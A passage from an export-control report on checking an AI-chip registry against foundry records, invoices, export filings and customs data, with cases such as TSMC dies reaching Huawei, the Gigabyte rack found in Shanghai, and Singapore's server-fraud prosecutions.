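1. It hashes each chip's ID to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. Adding a different random number to each ID stops outsiders from testing guesses.
2. It hashes the results in pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
3. It hashes those two together to get the root, R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).
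4. It publishes R and keeps everything else private.

Changing any ID changes R. Suppose an inspector later finds chip 3 in a seized server. TSMC hands over that chip's random number together with h₄ and h₁₂, and the inspector recomputes R and compares it with the published value. The other chips' IDs stay secret. For an archive of 63,000 chips, TSMC would hand over 16 hashes, and for ten million chips, only 24.

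Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a new root whenever it adds a batch of IDs, without disclosing the batch's size, and says this would cost practically nothing. The same kind of tree is already well tested in Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that secure websites, which has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

A published root would prove that a given ID was in the archive by a certain date and that nobody has altered the entry since. An owner would also struggle to disguise the chip itself. Someone with electrical access can spoil the ID by burning more fuses, but changing it to an ID of their choosing would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuitry with an ion beam.

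The root doesn't show where a chip is, as Cankaya acknowledges. To track chips, each company in the supply chain could sign the chip's ID when it passes the chip on, a method Cankaya takes from a 2019 paper by Zhang and Guin. The root also doesn't prove that the archive was complete to begin with. Cankaya considers this threat contrived, since TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is a fair answer for chips that already exist, but it is weaker for future batches, because a foundry under pressure could leave some dies out of each new batch and the root would look normal. Telling an auditor the size of each batch would help, since the auditor could compare it with the number of wafers.

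If TSMC sorts the IDs before building the tree, it can prove that an ID is absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries that the ID would fall between. Without sorting, it would have to open the whole archive to the inspector.

All of this presumes that TSMC has kept such an archive, which remains Cankaya's inference.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The totals in a production balance can match exactly even when chips go to a prohibited customer. US rules restrict Huawei from receiving goods made with American technology, including chips from TSMC's factories. But in October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the die reportedly matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments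 and suspended shipments to Sophgo. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo denied ever having direct or indirect business dealings with Huawei.

Estimates of the quantity differ. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that nearly three million chips matched Sophgo's design and likely ended up with Huawei, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, that Huawei by then had more than two million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

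The estimated value of the wafers is consistent with either figure. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that TSMC had produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo. If each wafer cost $10,000 and held 80 of these dies, Sophgo would have bought 50,000 wafers containing four million dies. A 50 percent yield would leave two million good dies, and a 75 percent yield would leave three million. TSMC's wafer maps could presumably show which figure is correct.

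Whatever the exact number, TSMC's output appears to have matched its order book. Sophgo ordered wafers of a particular design, and TSMC made, billed for and shipped them. According to Moolenaar's letter, Sophgo ordered the dies as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. If so, the design, quantity and price were genuine, and only Sophgo's statement of who the chips were for was false. A registry filled from TSMC's order book would have listed Sophgo as the holder of millions of dies, and comparing it with the factory's records would not have revealed the error.

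Comparing the registry with packaging records might have revealed that Sophgo's dies were going to Huawei. The dies left TSMC unpackaged, so another company had to join them to memory, and its records would show what it was building. Sophgo should also have had either a huge stock of dies or products on sale that contained them. An auditor who asked to see some of those products and read the chip IDs inside would not have needed to wait for a teardown of a Huawei processor to discover the diversion.

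Huawei was still using the dies long after the shipments stopped. TechInsights (2025) completed its initial analyses of the newer Ascend 910C in August 2025, and *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* (Notebookcheck) reports that a teardown again found TSMC silicon, alongside memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Notebookcheck expected the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become Huawei's bottleneck. If so, the memory count gives a better estimate than the die count of how many processors Huawei can finish.

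The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the offending transactions were worth $500 million and the rules allow a fine of up to twice their value. In August 2026, Moolenaar's letter still described the penalty as potential.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to this kind of evasion with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It had since concluded that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits, and that customers could lie about performance in ways that were hard for a foundry to check. Some contracts barred foundries from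 analysing the design file. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and have another firm package it into something more powerful.

The rule requires a foundry or packaging firm that wants to export a logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced technology to presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip that needs a licence. There are three ways to overcome the presumption.

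| Who vouches for the chip | Condition | Change in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized" | None: this route stays open |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself and confirms that the transistor count is under the limit | Closed to designers linked to certain countries |
| A packaging firm on BIS's approved list | It packages the chip and confirms that the transistor count is under the limit | Closed to the same designers |

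The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package, compared with 80 billion in the H100. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the limit can be as high as about 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains HBM. BIS chose these measures because a foundry knows its own manufacturing process and can find out the transistor count by talking to the packaging firm. In effect, the rule makes the two companies share information about what the dies became, which did not happen when TSMC shipped Sophgo's dies.

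The initial list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and the list of packaging firms had 24, including TSMC. A designer can be authorized without individual approval if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a country that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers lower-risk, has no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to supply information for the foundry to pass on. BIS meant this status to be temporary. Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS (2026) later moved the deadline to 31 December 2026.

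Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the restricted chips they make for authorized designers. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, the product names, the model numbers if known, and the quantity sold. It also includes a vetting form, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight forwarder or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If any answer is "yes" and the concern is unresolved, the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead. The first reports, for the period from 31 January to 30 April 2025, were due by the end of May.

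These reports leave out most AI chips, so they seem to offer only a partial factory-side check on a registry. The reporting duty does not cover chips made for approved designers, so TSMC need not report what it makes for Nvidia or AMD, although BIS says it may require reporting for approved companies that cause concern. The reports also give quantities by product rather than individual IDs, and they cover sales but not scrap or work in progress. BIS could use them to match counts for the smaller designers, but it could not reconcile total production with sales, scrap and work in progress.

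For a time it was unclear whether the rule still applied. Its worldwide licence requirement came from another January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Moolenaar warned in his letter that foundries might conclude they could ship unpackaged dies again, although as far as his committee knew, TSMC and others had kept to the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and keeps the presumption for foundries while narrowing the ways around it. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean trade paper Electronic Times, a foundry's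 or packaging firm's statement is no longer enough if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of the country groups that include China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer now needs approved or authorized status, or else the exporter needs a licence.

이 describes the target as a Chinese-funded front company in Southeast Asia that splits a design into dies below the transistor limit and orders them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. Transistor counts offer little protection against this scheme because each count can be accurate even when the designer misrepresents itself. The change also burdens honest firms. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the two closed routes, and six of the 24 approved packaging firms are Korean companies that could lose their business.

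## Comparing the registry with invoices and vendor shipping records

Factory records stop when a module leaves for its first buyer. After that, evidence of who holds a chip comes mostly from invoices and shipping records, which sellers keep to collect payment and handle complaints.

### How far the designer's books reach

Nvidia often sells its chips through intermediaries rather than directly to the company that will run them. In a long sales chain, Nvidia invoices a server maker, which sells the finished servers to a distributor, a wholesaler that holds stock for a region. The distributor sells them to a reseller, which sells them to the end user, perhaps with installation and support. Large cloud companies usually order directly from the server maker.

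Each company normally sees only the invoices it sends and receives. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that one direct customer accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue and another for 14 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia counts server makers and distributors as direct customers, so its sales ledger may contain little more than the name of the company that assembled the server for much of its output.

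Suppose the registry lists a cloud company in Malaysia as a module's holder, while Nvidia's invoice names a server maker in Taiwan. Both entries can be right, but an auditor needs the invoices of everyone in between to connect them. Electronics vendors commonly ask distributors for point-of-sale reports that name the next buyer. These reports reduce the auditor's work, but if a distributor gives a false name, the vendor copies it into its own database.

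According to Tom's Hardware, Super Micro said in 2026 that suspects had used deception to acquire 50 servers it had sold to an authorised reseller. Authorities in Taiwan seized the servers. If the company's account is correct, its invoice was accurate and the deception occurred in the next sale.

Vendors can look past the first buyer by visiting the customer. According to a document from prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, cited by PBS, company staff must check the client on site when a purchase exceeds eight high-end AI servers. A buyer could stay under that threshold by splitting an order among several companies, so an auditor should group invoices by delivery address and owner as well as by buyer. The visits also depend on the reliability of the staff who make them. In the same case, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over illegal exports of AI servers to China, including people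 who had worked for Nvidia and Super Micro.

### Bill-to, ship-to and end user

A single order can involve several addresses. Suppose the Singapore office of an American cloud company buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia.

| Field | Meaning | Entry for this order | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill-to | Who receives the invoice | Singapore office | Large groups often pay from one office for goods that go elsewhere |
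| Ship-to | Where the seller delivers | A freight forwarder's warehouse in Malaysia | The warehouse may be only a stop on the way |
| End user | Who will run the chips | Malaysian subsidiary | The buyer supplies the name, and the seller may not check it |
| Headquarters | Home country of the buyer's parent | United States | The chips may never go there |

A registry needs to record the end user and the place of installation. An auditor who compared the registry's locations with bill-to addresses would find a discrepancy on this order even though everyone had behaved properly.

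Nvidia's figures for Singapore caused this confusion on a large scale. In the three months to October 2024, Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, about $7.7 billion of $35.1 billion. For the full fiscal year, Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists $23.68 billion for Singapore and $17.11 billion for China. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in January 2025, American lawmakers suspected that restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. According to The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws* (2025), Nvidia replied that its filings gave "bill to" rather than "ship to" locations, and that many customers used Singapore entities to buy products destined for the United States and the West.

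Singapore's trade ministry then said in its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025) that physical deliveries of Nvidia products to Singapore came to less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. Heijmans (2025) dates that figure to the same quarter, so more than $7 billion of what Nvidia billed to Singapore that quarter went elsewhere. In a further exchange, published as *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), the minister explained that global companies commonly centralise billing in their hubs.

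The gap between 22 percent and 1 percent is therefore not evidence of diversion. The 1 percent figure isn't strong evidence against it either, because it covers only products "sold by Nvidia". A Dell server with eight Nvidia chips is Dell's product, and Nvidia may record those chips under the location of Dell's assembler. Many such servers could pass through Singapore without affecting either percentage.

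In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia switched to reporting revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters, which put $149.6 billion of that year's sales in the United States. Nvidia warns in the same filing, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters. Nvidia says its earlier method used the billing location, although The Energy Mag describes it as the shipping destination. The Malaysian servers in the table would have counted as Singapore sales under the old method and would count as American sales under the new one, so neither method places them in Malaysia.

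### Timing, credit notes and bundles

Even when the address is right, an invoice and a registry entry for the same server may fall in different periods, because the seller may invoice it when it leaves the warehouse while the holder registers it on arrival. An auditor therefore works out how many new registry entries the quarter's invoices should have produced. The figures below are invented and assume eight chips per server.

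| | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Invoiced this quarter | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| Still in transit on the last day | −75 | −600 |
| Invoiced last quarter, delivered in this one | +60 | +480 |
| Returned for credit | −15 | −120 |
| Delivered as samples, without an invoice | +9 | +72 |
| **Expected new entries** | **1,229** | **9,832** |
| Actual new entries | 1,225 | 9,800 |
| **Unexplained difference** | **4** | **32** |

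The raw discrepancy was 200 chips, and ordinary business activity explains all but 32 of them. The auditor can now ask the seller for the serial numbers of the four servers that account for those 32 chips.

Credit notes, which reduce or cancel an earlier invoice, need particular care because sellers issue them for both returns and rebates, and only a return reduces the number of chips customers hold. If a seller grants a $3 million rebate, someone who estimates the number of chips by dividing net revenue by $30,000 a chip will wrongly deduct 100 chips. For returns, as with repairs, the auditor should also ask for a receipt from whoever took the goods back.

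Invoices can also bundle chips with other products. One line for a server may cover eight accelerators, ordinary processors, network cards and three years of support at a single price. As with customs declarations, the auditor needs the exact model to work out the number of chips.

Reporting calendars differ too. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers a quarter that ended on 26 April, with revenue of $81.6 billion. Trade statistics normally follow the calendar, so their nearest quarter ended on 31 March. At Nvidia's average rate of sales that quarter, the 26 days in between account for about $23 billion. Nvidia's last quarter of fiscal 2027 will also have 14 weeks instead of 13, which adds almost 8 percent to selling time without any growth in demand. Customers owed Nvidia $40.7 billion at the end of the April quarter, half of that quarter's revenue, so payments in bank records would trail invoices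 by about six weeks on average.

It is easy to compare revenue from different periods by mistake. In the Singapore parliamentary exchange, a member compared about $7 billion of Singapore revenue with Nvidia's $91 billion for nine months and described it as around 20 percent. The $7 billion is less than 8 percent of $91 billion and appears to cover a single quarter.

### Turning revenue into units

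Outsiders rarely see itemised invoices, so they estimate units from published revenue:

units = revenue × share from AI chips ÷ average revenue per chip.

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) cites customs data showing that one importer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, imported more than 136,000 GPUs worth over $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. That average is only a rough guide to price, because it covers several models from 2023 to 2025 and declared customs values follow their own rules.

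Suppose that 75 to 90 percent of revenue came from AI chips and the systems around them, and that each chip brought in $30,000 to $45,000.

- Low estimate: $96.2 billion × 0.75 ÷ $45,000 ≈ 1.6 million chips
- High estimate: $96.2 billion × 0.90 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 2.9 million chips

The two estimates differ by about 1.3 million chips, or nearly 18,000 racks of 72. Like the estimates of Huawei's output, a range this wide is too coarse to reveal a missing shipment, but it can show whether a registry covers most of the market or only a small part. Itemised invoices remove both sources of uncertainty, because a line for one 72-chip rack means 72 chips whatever the customer paid.

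### The volume limit on H200 sales to China

One US export rule depends directly on sales records. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review of licences for China. Among other conditions, an exporter may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. BIS measures the amount in total processing performance, but because the comparison is between units of the same product, counting chips gives the same answer. If U is the number shipped to American customers and C the number shipped to China,

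C ≤ U/2.

If 100,000 H200s count as US sales, Nvidia could send up to 50,000 to China. But suppose 20,000 of those chips were invoiced to US companies and went to data centres in Malaysia. If only chips that stayed in the United States count, the US total is 80,000 and the limit is 40,000, so an exporter that had already shipped 50,000 would be 10,000 over. Headquarters and billing addresses don't show where the chips went, and neither do Nvidia's invoices to a server maker in Taiwan. Finding out requires collecting the server makers' records of where the finished machines went.

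Diversion would loosen the export limit. If a front company in the United States bought 1,000 H200s and smuggled them to China, the ledger would still count them as American sales, which would allow 500 more lawful exports. Returns lower the limit, so an exporter could exceed it retroactively if American customers returned many chips after the Chinese shipments had left.

In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small numbers of H200s to specific Chinese customers, after an inspection in the United States. Nvidia had made no sales under the licence by late that month. The inspection could help with reconciliation if the inspectors recorded serial numbers, because an H200 found in China without an inspection record would be suspect. The terms still appear to apply, since Faisal reports that the government was allowing H200 sales case by case in December 2026. It is less certain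 that BIS has kept the limit at exactly half.

### Tracing a machine back to its sale

Matching whole lists works only if both lists are reasonably complete. When a machine turns up in the wrong place, an investigator needs much less:

1. Read the serial number from the machine, a photograph or a document.
2. Identify the manufacturer, often through its online warranty check.
3. Ask the manufacturer which customer it invoiced and where it delivered.
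4. Ask that customer who bought the machine next, and repeat until someone has no record or refuses to answer.

The best place to investigate is the point where answers about the machine's whereabouts stop. That gap doesn't prove the last named buyer did anything wrong, because a thief or dishonest freight forwarder could have taken the machine.

### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

The most detailed public example comes from filings for a bank loan. In November 2026 a company called Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered computing hardware as collateral. The lender's filings included the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs. They placed the rack at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. Shipping Blackwell chips to China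 has always required a US licence. Bloomberg published its findings on 27 November, and The Business Times carried the report as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

A second borrower, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a server with Blackwell chips at the same site when it obtained a 90 million yuan loan in late 2025. It also listed 32 servers with H200s, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

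Bloomberg's reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it. Stan reports that Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer, citing company policy. Three days later, Gigabyte spokesperson Vincent Liu said at a press conference that the company had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte said that the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that the company did not know how it had got there.

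*Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, is more cautious, saying that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai was the one it had sent to Malaysia. The two reports are compatible if Gigabyte had matched the serial number to its records but had not yet confirmed that the rack was the same machine. A serial number in a loan document proves only that somebody knew the number. The filing is better evidence than a borrower's unsupported claim because the bank had a good reason to check that its collateral existed, but borrowers sometimes deceive banks. An inspector could settle the matter by reading the GPU serial numbers inside the rack and comparing them with Gigabyte's factory list.

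The $14 million loan is oddly large for a single rack. At $34,000 a chip, 72 GPUs would cost about $2.4 million, and even at twice that price, about $5 million. Either the collateral included more equipment or restricted hardware commands a very high price in Shanghai. Reuters separately found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million in AI equipment to raise money. Much of that equipment was listed at the same site.

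Gigabyte's trace left most of the route unknown. The company did not name the Malaysian customer, so outsiders could not ask that customer whether it had resold, lent or lost the rack. Gigabyte also declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Shipping records that Reuters had reviewed earlier listed Gigabyte's server unit as a supplier of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, but sales to Indonesia do not account for the rack that went to Malaysia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed ordinary commercial cooperation.

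The sale seems to have had proper paperwork. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Gigabyte described the rack as a licensed sample, and Reuters reports that the company required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. A registry filled from Gigabyte's records would therefore have listed the rack in Malaysia with a valid licence number. If the rack was a free sample, a comparison with paid invoices might have missed it, but shipping records would have included it.

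About a year passed between the delivery and Bloomberg's report. Gigabyte believes it made further small shipments to the same customer in the meantime, and says it will stop if it finds the customer broke their agreement. As of 30 November, neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted the company. An early request to see the rack in Malaysia, or a routine search of Chinese collateral filings for registered serial numbers, might have revealed a problem before those later shipments.

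### The Singapore prosecutions

Prosecutors in Singapore are challenging end-user entries in court. After an anonymous tip-off, police and customs officers began investigating companies that had bought servers from American suppliers and sent them on to Malaysia. The first charges came in February 2025. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that prosecutors charged three Aperia Group companies and a fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, in July 2026.

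Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Aperia's chief executive, chief financial officer and head of sales conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus. The three executives allegedly told the suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The man who controlled Luxuriate Your Life allegedly told Super Micro that he was an employee and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. Courts have not yet decided these charges.

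On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The charges are for money laundering, not for the statements to suppliers. He allegedly consented to offences by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud. If every server held eight chips, the total would be 7,336, but the authorities have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips.

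If the allegations are true, the suppliers' files named an Aperia company as the end user, while Aperia International's sales records would have included 41 sales to other companies. An auditor with both sets of records could have found the conflict by checking whether the serial numbers of any hardware Aperia had promised to keep later appeared on its invoices. No supplier could have run that check alone, because none had Aperia's sales ledger.

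Singapore's police could obtain local companies' declarations but needed foreign records to test them. The Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that officers were trying to find out whether servers had left Malaysia for another destination, contrary to the buyers' declarations. They asked for information about Super Micro, which the ministry says gave limited cooperation, and repeatedly sought help from the US Justice Department and the FBI. *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026) contrasts the ministry's account with Super Micro's claim that it cooperated.

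As early as March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister said he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over Megaspeed's declarations, but they are still investigating the company. *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Singapore and the United States agreed in November to keep communicating about the investigations involving Megaspeed and Super Micro.

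Even complete sales records might not reveal every prohibited user. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the man behind Luxuriate Your Life had allegedly helped build a network that supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers. Customers can rent chips over the internet without moving them, so the invoice, delivery address and count at the data centre can all match while someone in China uses the chips.

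## Comparing the registry with export filings and customs data

An invoice records a change of owner, while an export or import declaration records goods crossing a border. Lying on a declaration carries legal penalties, and customs officers can open the crate to check the contents against the declaration. But declarations contain much less detail about individual chips than a vendor's sales database.

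### What a US export filing contains

The Census Bureau's Foreign Trade Regulations set out what an American exporter must declare. The exporter or its freight forwarder must file electronically before the goods leave if the goods under one tariff code are worth more than $2,500 or the shipment needs a licence. Almost any shipment of AI chips from the United States exceeds the $2,500 threshold, since a single H100 costs far more.

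| Field | What the filer enters | Use in a comparison with the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Name, address and tax number | Finds the company that should have reported to the registry |
| Ultimate consignee | Name, address and type (direct consumer, government, reseller or other) | Should match the first foreign holder |
| Intermediate consignee | Any agent or forwarder that receives the goods on the way | Explains a delivery to a warehouse |
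| Destination | Country where the goods are meant to end up | Should match the holder's country |
| Transport | Date, port, carrier and method | Helps match a filing to an air waybill |
| Goods | Tariff code and a description in words | Narrows the search to computing hardware |
| Quantity | Units, and shipping weight | Gives a count after conversion from servers to chips |
| Value | Price, with transport as far as the US port | Allows a rough check on the quantity |
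| Export control classification | A code such as 3A090 or 4A090 | Separates restricted chips from ordinary ones |
| Licence | Type of authorisation, and the licence number if there is one | Connects the shipment to BIS's licence file |

Exporters complete an export filing before the chips leave, so the destination it lists is where they intend to send them. If the chips end up elsewhere, a filing that was accurate when submitted can be wrong a week later.

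The classification code is the most useful filter, but a search for only 3A090 and 4A090 would miss many servers. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also lists 5A992.z for servers that contain restricted chips. Category 5 covers encryption, which most servers perform, and the "z" marks servers that also exceed the limits for AI chips.

No field records the serial number of a chip, module or server. Used vehicles are the only products that the general filing identifies individually. The exporter must enter the vehicle identification number and the title number, and give customs the title documents and access to the vehicle at least 72 hours before export. Officers can then check the identification number against a database of stolen cars. The United States introduced this identity check at the border because thieves were shipping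 cars abroad.

A registry could get part of the same benefit without changing the export form. The government's filing system assigns a unique transaction number to every accepted filing. If exporters had to enter that number in the registry next to each chip's serial number, an auditor could compare the number of chips listed under each filing with the quantity declared. If a filing covered eight servers under 4A090 and the registry had no entries with its transaction number, the auditor would know that somebody had failed to register them.

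Only the government could run this check. US law keeps individual filings confidential, so outsiders see monthly totals by tariff code and country.

### Other goods that need serial numbers

BIS already collects serial numbers for some exports through separate reports. As of March 2026, *Part 743*, the section of the export regulations on special reporting, contained two such requirements. Companies that ship more than 100 thermal imaging cameras of a certain type to friendly countries without an individual licence must list the serial number of every camera that has a serial number. Companies that export high-performance computers to a group of destinations called Computer Tier 3 have until the end of the following month to report the model and serial numbers, the end user's name and address, the licence number and the air waybill number.

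The computer report has nearly everything a chip registry needs. Grunewald and Aird took the 1996 rule requiring it as their precedent and said the rule had fallen out of use, but BIS never removed the rule from the regulations. It probably covers some AI servers. It applies above a limit on Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, a long format that physics simulations need and AI mostly does not. A server with eight H100s performs about 270 trillion of these calculations a second, which BIS's weighting converts to a score of at least 80, above the limit of 70. Nvidia cut 64-bit performance sharply in its newer B300, so a server with eight of those scores below 10 and falls outside the rule, even though it is more powerful for AI.

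The destinations covered are also a poor fit. Computer Tier 3 leaves out Malaysia and Singapore but includes China, where legal shipments already need a licence. The duty applies only to exports, not to reexports from one foreign country to another.

BIS requires less information in the reports it designed for AI chips. The quarterly foundry reports do not include serial numbers. For chips just below the control limits, BIS created a licence exception that requires the exporter to notify it in some cases. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024), those notifications give the chip's processing performance, the parties, and the volume and value of the shipment. BIS has handled serial numbers for cameras since 2009, so the obstacle to requiring more information does not seem to be administrative.

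### Shipments that never pass through the United States

A US export filing exists only for goods that leave the United States. If a Taiwanese company builds a rack in Taiwan and flies it to Kuala Lumpur, US export controls apply to the rack because of the technology in it, but no one files with the Census Bureau. Taiwan's customs service receives an export declaration, and Malaysia's may receive an import declaration. Neither declaration normally includes the US classification code.

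Most AI servers are made outside the United States, so a registry that relied on US export filings would miss much of the trade that matters most for diversion. Before November 2026, a company could ship a foreign-made server rack to Malaysia without an American licence, provided that neither the buyer nor its parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country. The US government might have had no record of the sale. Because such shipments needed no American licence, the licence that Gigabyte mentioned for the rack later reported in Shanghai was probably Taiwanese.

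H200s for China are an exception. Under the January 2026 rule, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China, so every lawful shipment should produce a US export filing even though the chips come from Taiwan. The test records will be less complete, because JD Supra reports that the laboratory may test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. An H200 found in China without a test record could therefore have been outside the sample.

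The export filings should also show how many H200s left for China, which is one of the two numbers that the volume limit on those sales compares. For the other, the Bureau of Industry and Security counts only chips shipped to customers "for end use in the United States". Those chips have no export filings, so an auditor would need delivery records or a registry that covered domestic owners.

### What tariff codes mix together

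Customs services share a classification called the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a code mean the same thing everywhere. Those digits divide goods by form and function, with no category for AI.

| Code | Scope | AI hardware in it | What else is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | GPU packages before mounting | Chips for phones, cars and laptops |
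| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories for computers | Many GPU modules and baseboards | Memory modules, motherboards, cases |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator cards | Gaming graphics cards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete GPU servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers |

Two customs brokers acting in good faith can classify the same accelerator card differently, one under 8473.30 and the other under 8471.80. A GPU can also enter Malaysia on a baseboard, classified as a part, and leave inside a server, classified as a processing unit. Someone who tracked only the code for parts would see the GPU arrive but not leave.

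To estimate how many GPUs a customs total represents, an analyst divides by a price. Suppose that a server with eight GPUs costs between $280,000 and $360,000, which is $35,000 to $45,000 per GPU with the rest of the machine included. Servers worth $100 million then contain

- at least $100,000,000 ÷ $45,000 ≈ 2,200 GPUs;
- at most $100,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 2,900 GPUs.

That range holds if every machine in the total is an AI server. If ordinary servers make up 30 percent of the value, the range falls to between 1,600 and 2,000. The total under 8471.50 does not show what the actual share is.

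Individual declarations are more informative than totals because an analyst can use them to work out the price of each unit. Ten machines declared at $3.2 million cost $320,000 each and are very likely eight-GPU servers, which would not sell for $10,000 each. Weight helps when the quantity is missing or unreliable. An eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $320,000 it is worth roughly $2,500 a kilogram. An ordinary server that costs $10,000 and weighs 25 kilograms is worth $400 a kilogram. A declaration of "computer parts" at $2,500 a kilogram is therefore worth checking, although processors and memory modules can also reach that value.

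A smuggler can defeat the check by declaring a low price. The estimated number of chips is then too low, as is the duty, so the estimate fails for smuggled shipments, where accuracy matters most.

### Mirror comparisons

One country's exports to a partner should equal the partner's imports from it. Checking the two against each other is called a mirror comparison, and economists have long used it to look for smuggling and tax evasion. If Taiwan records $1 billion of servers going to Malaysia and Malaysia records $880 million arriving, $120 million of hardware seems to be missing.

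Most such gaps have ordinary causes. Exporters usually leave international freight and insurance out of the value, while importers usually include them. Goods that leave in March can arrive in April, so the two countries record them in different months. Many countries omit goods that stay in a free zone, an area near a port or airport where traders can store and forward shipments without importing them. The table shows the example with invented figures.

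| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Taiwan's recorded exports of servers to Malaysia | 1,000 |
| Freight and insurance | +10 |
| Still in transit at the end of the quarter | −60 |
| Shipped last quarter, arrived in this one | +45 |
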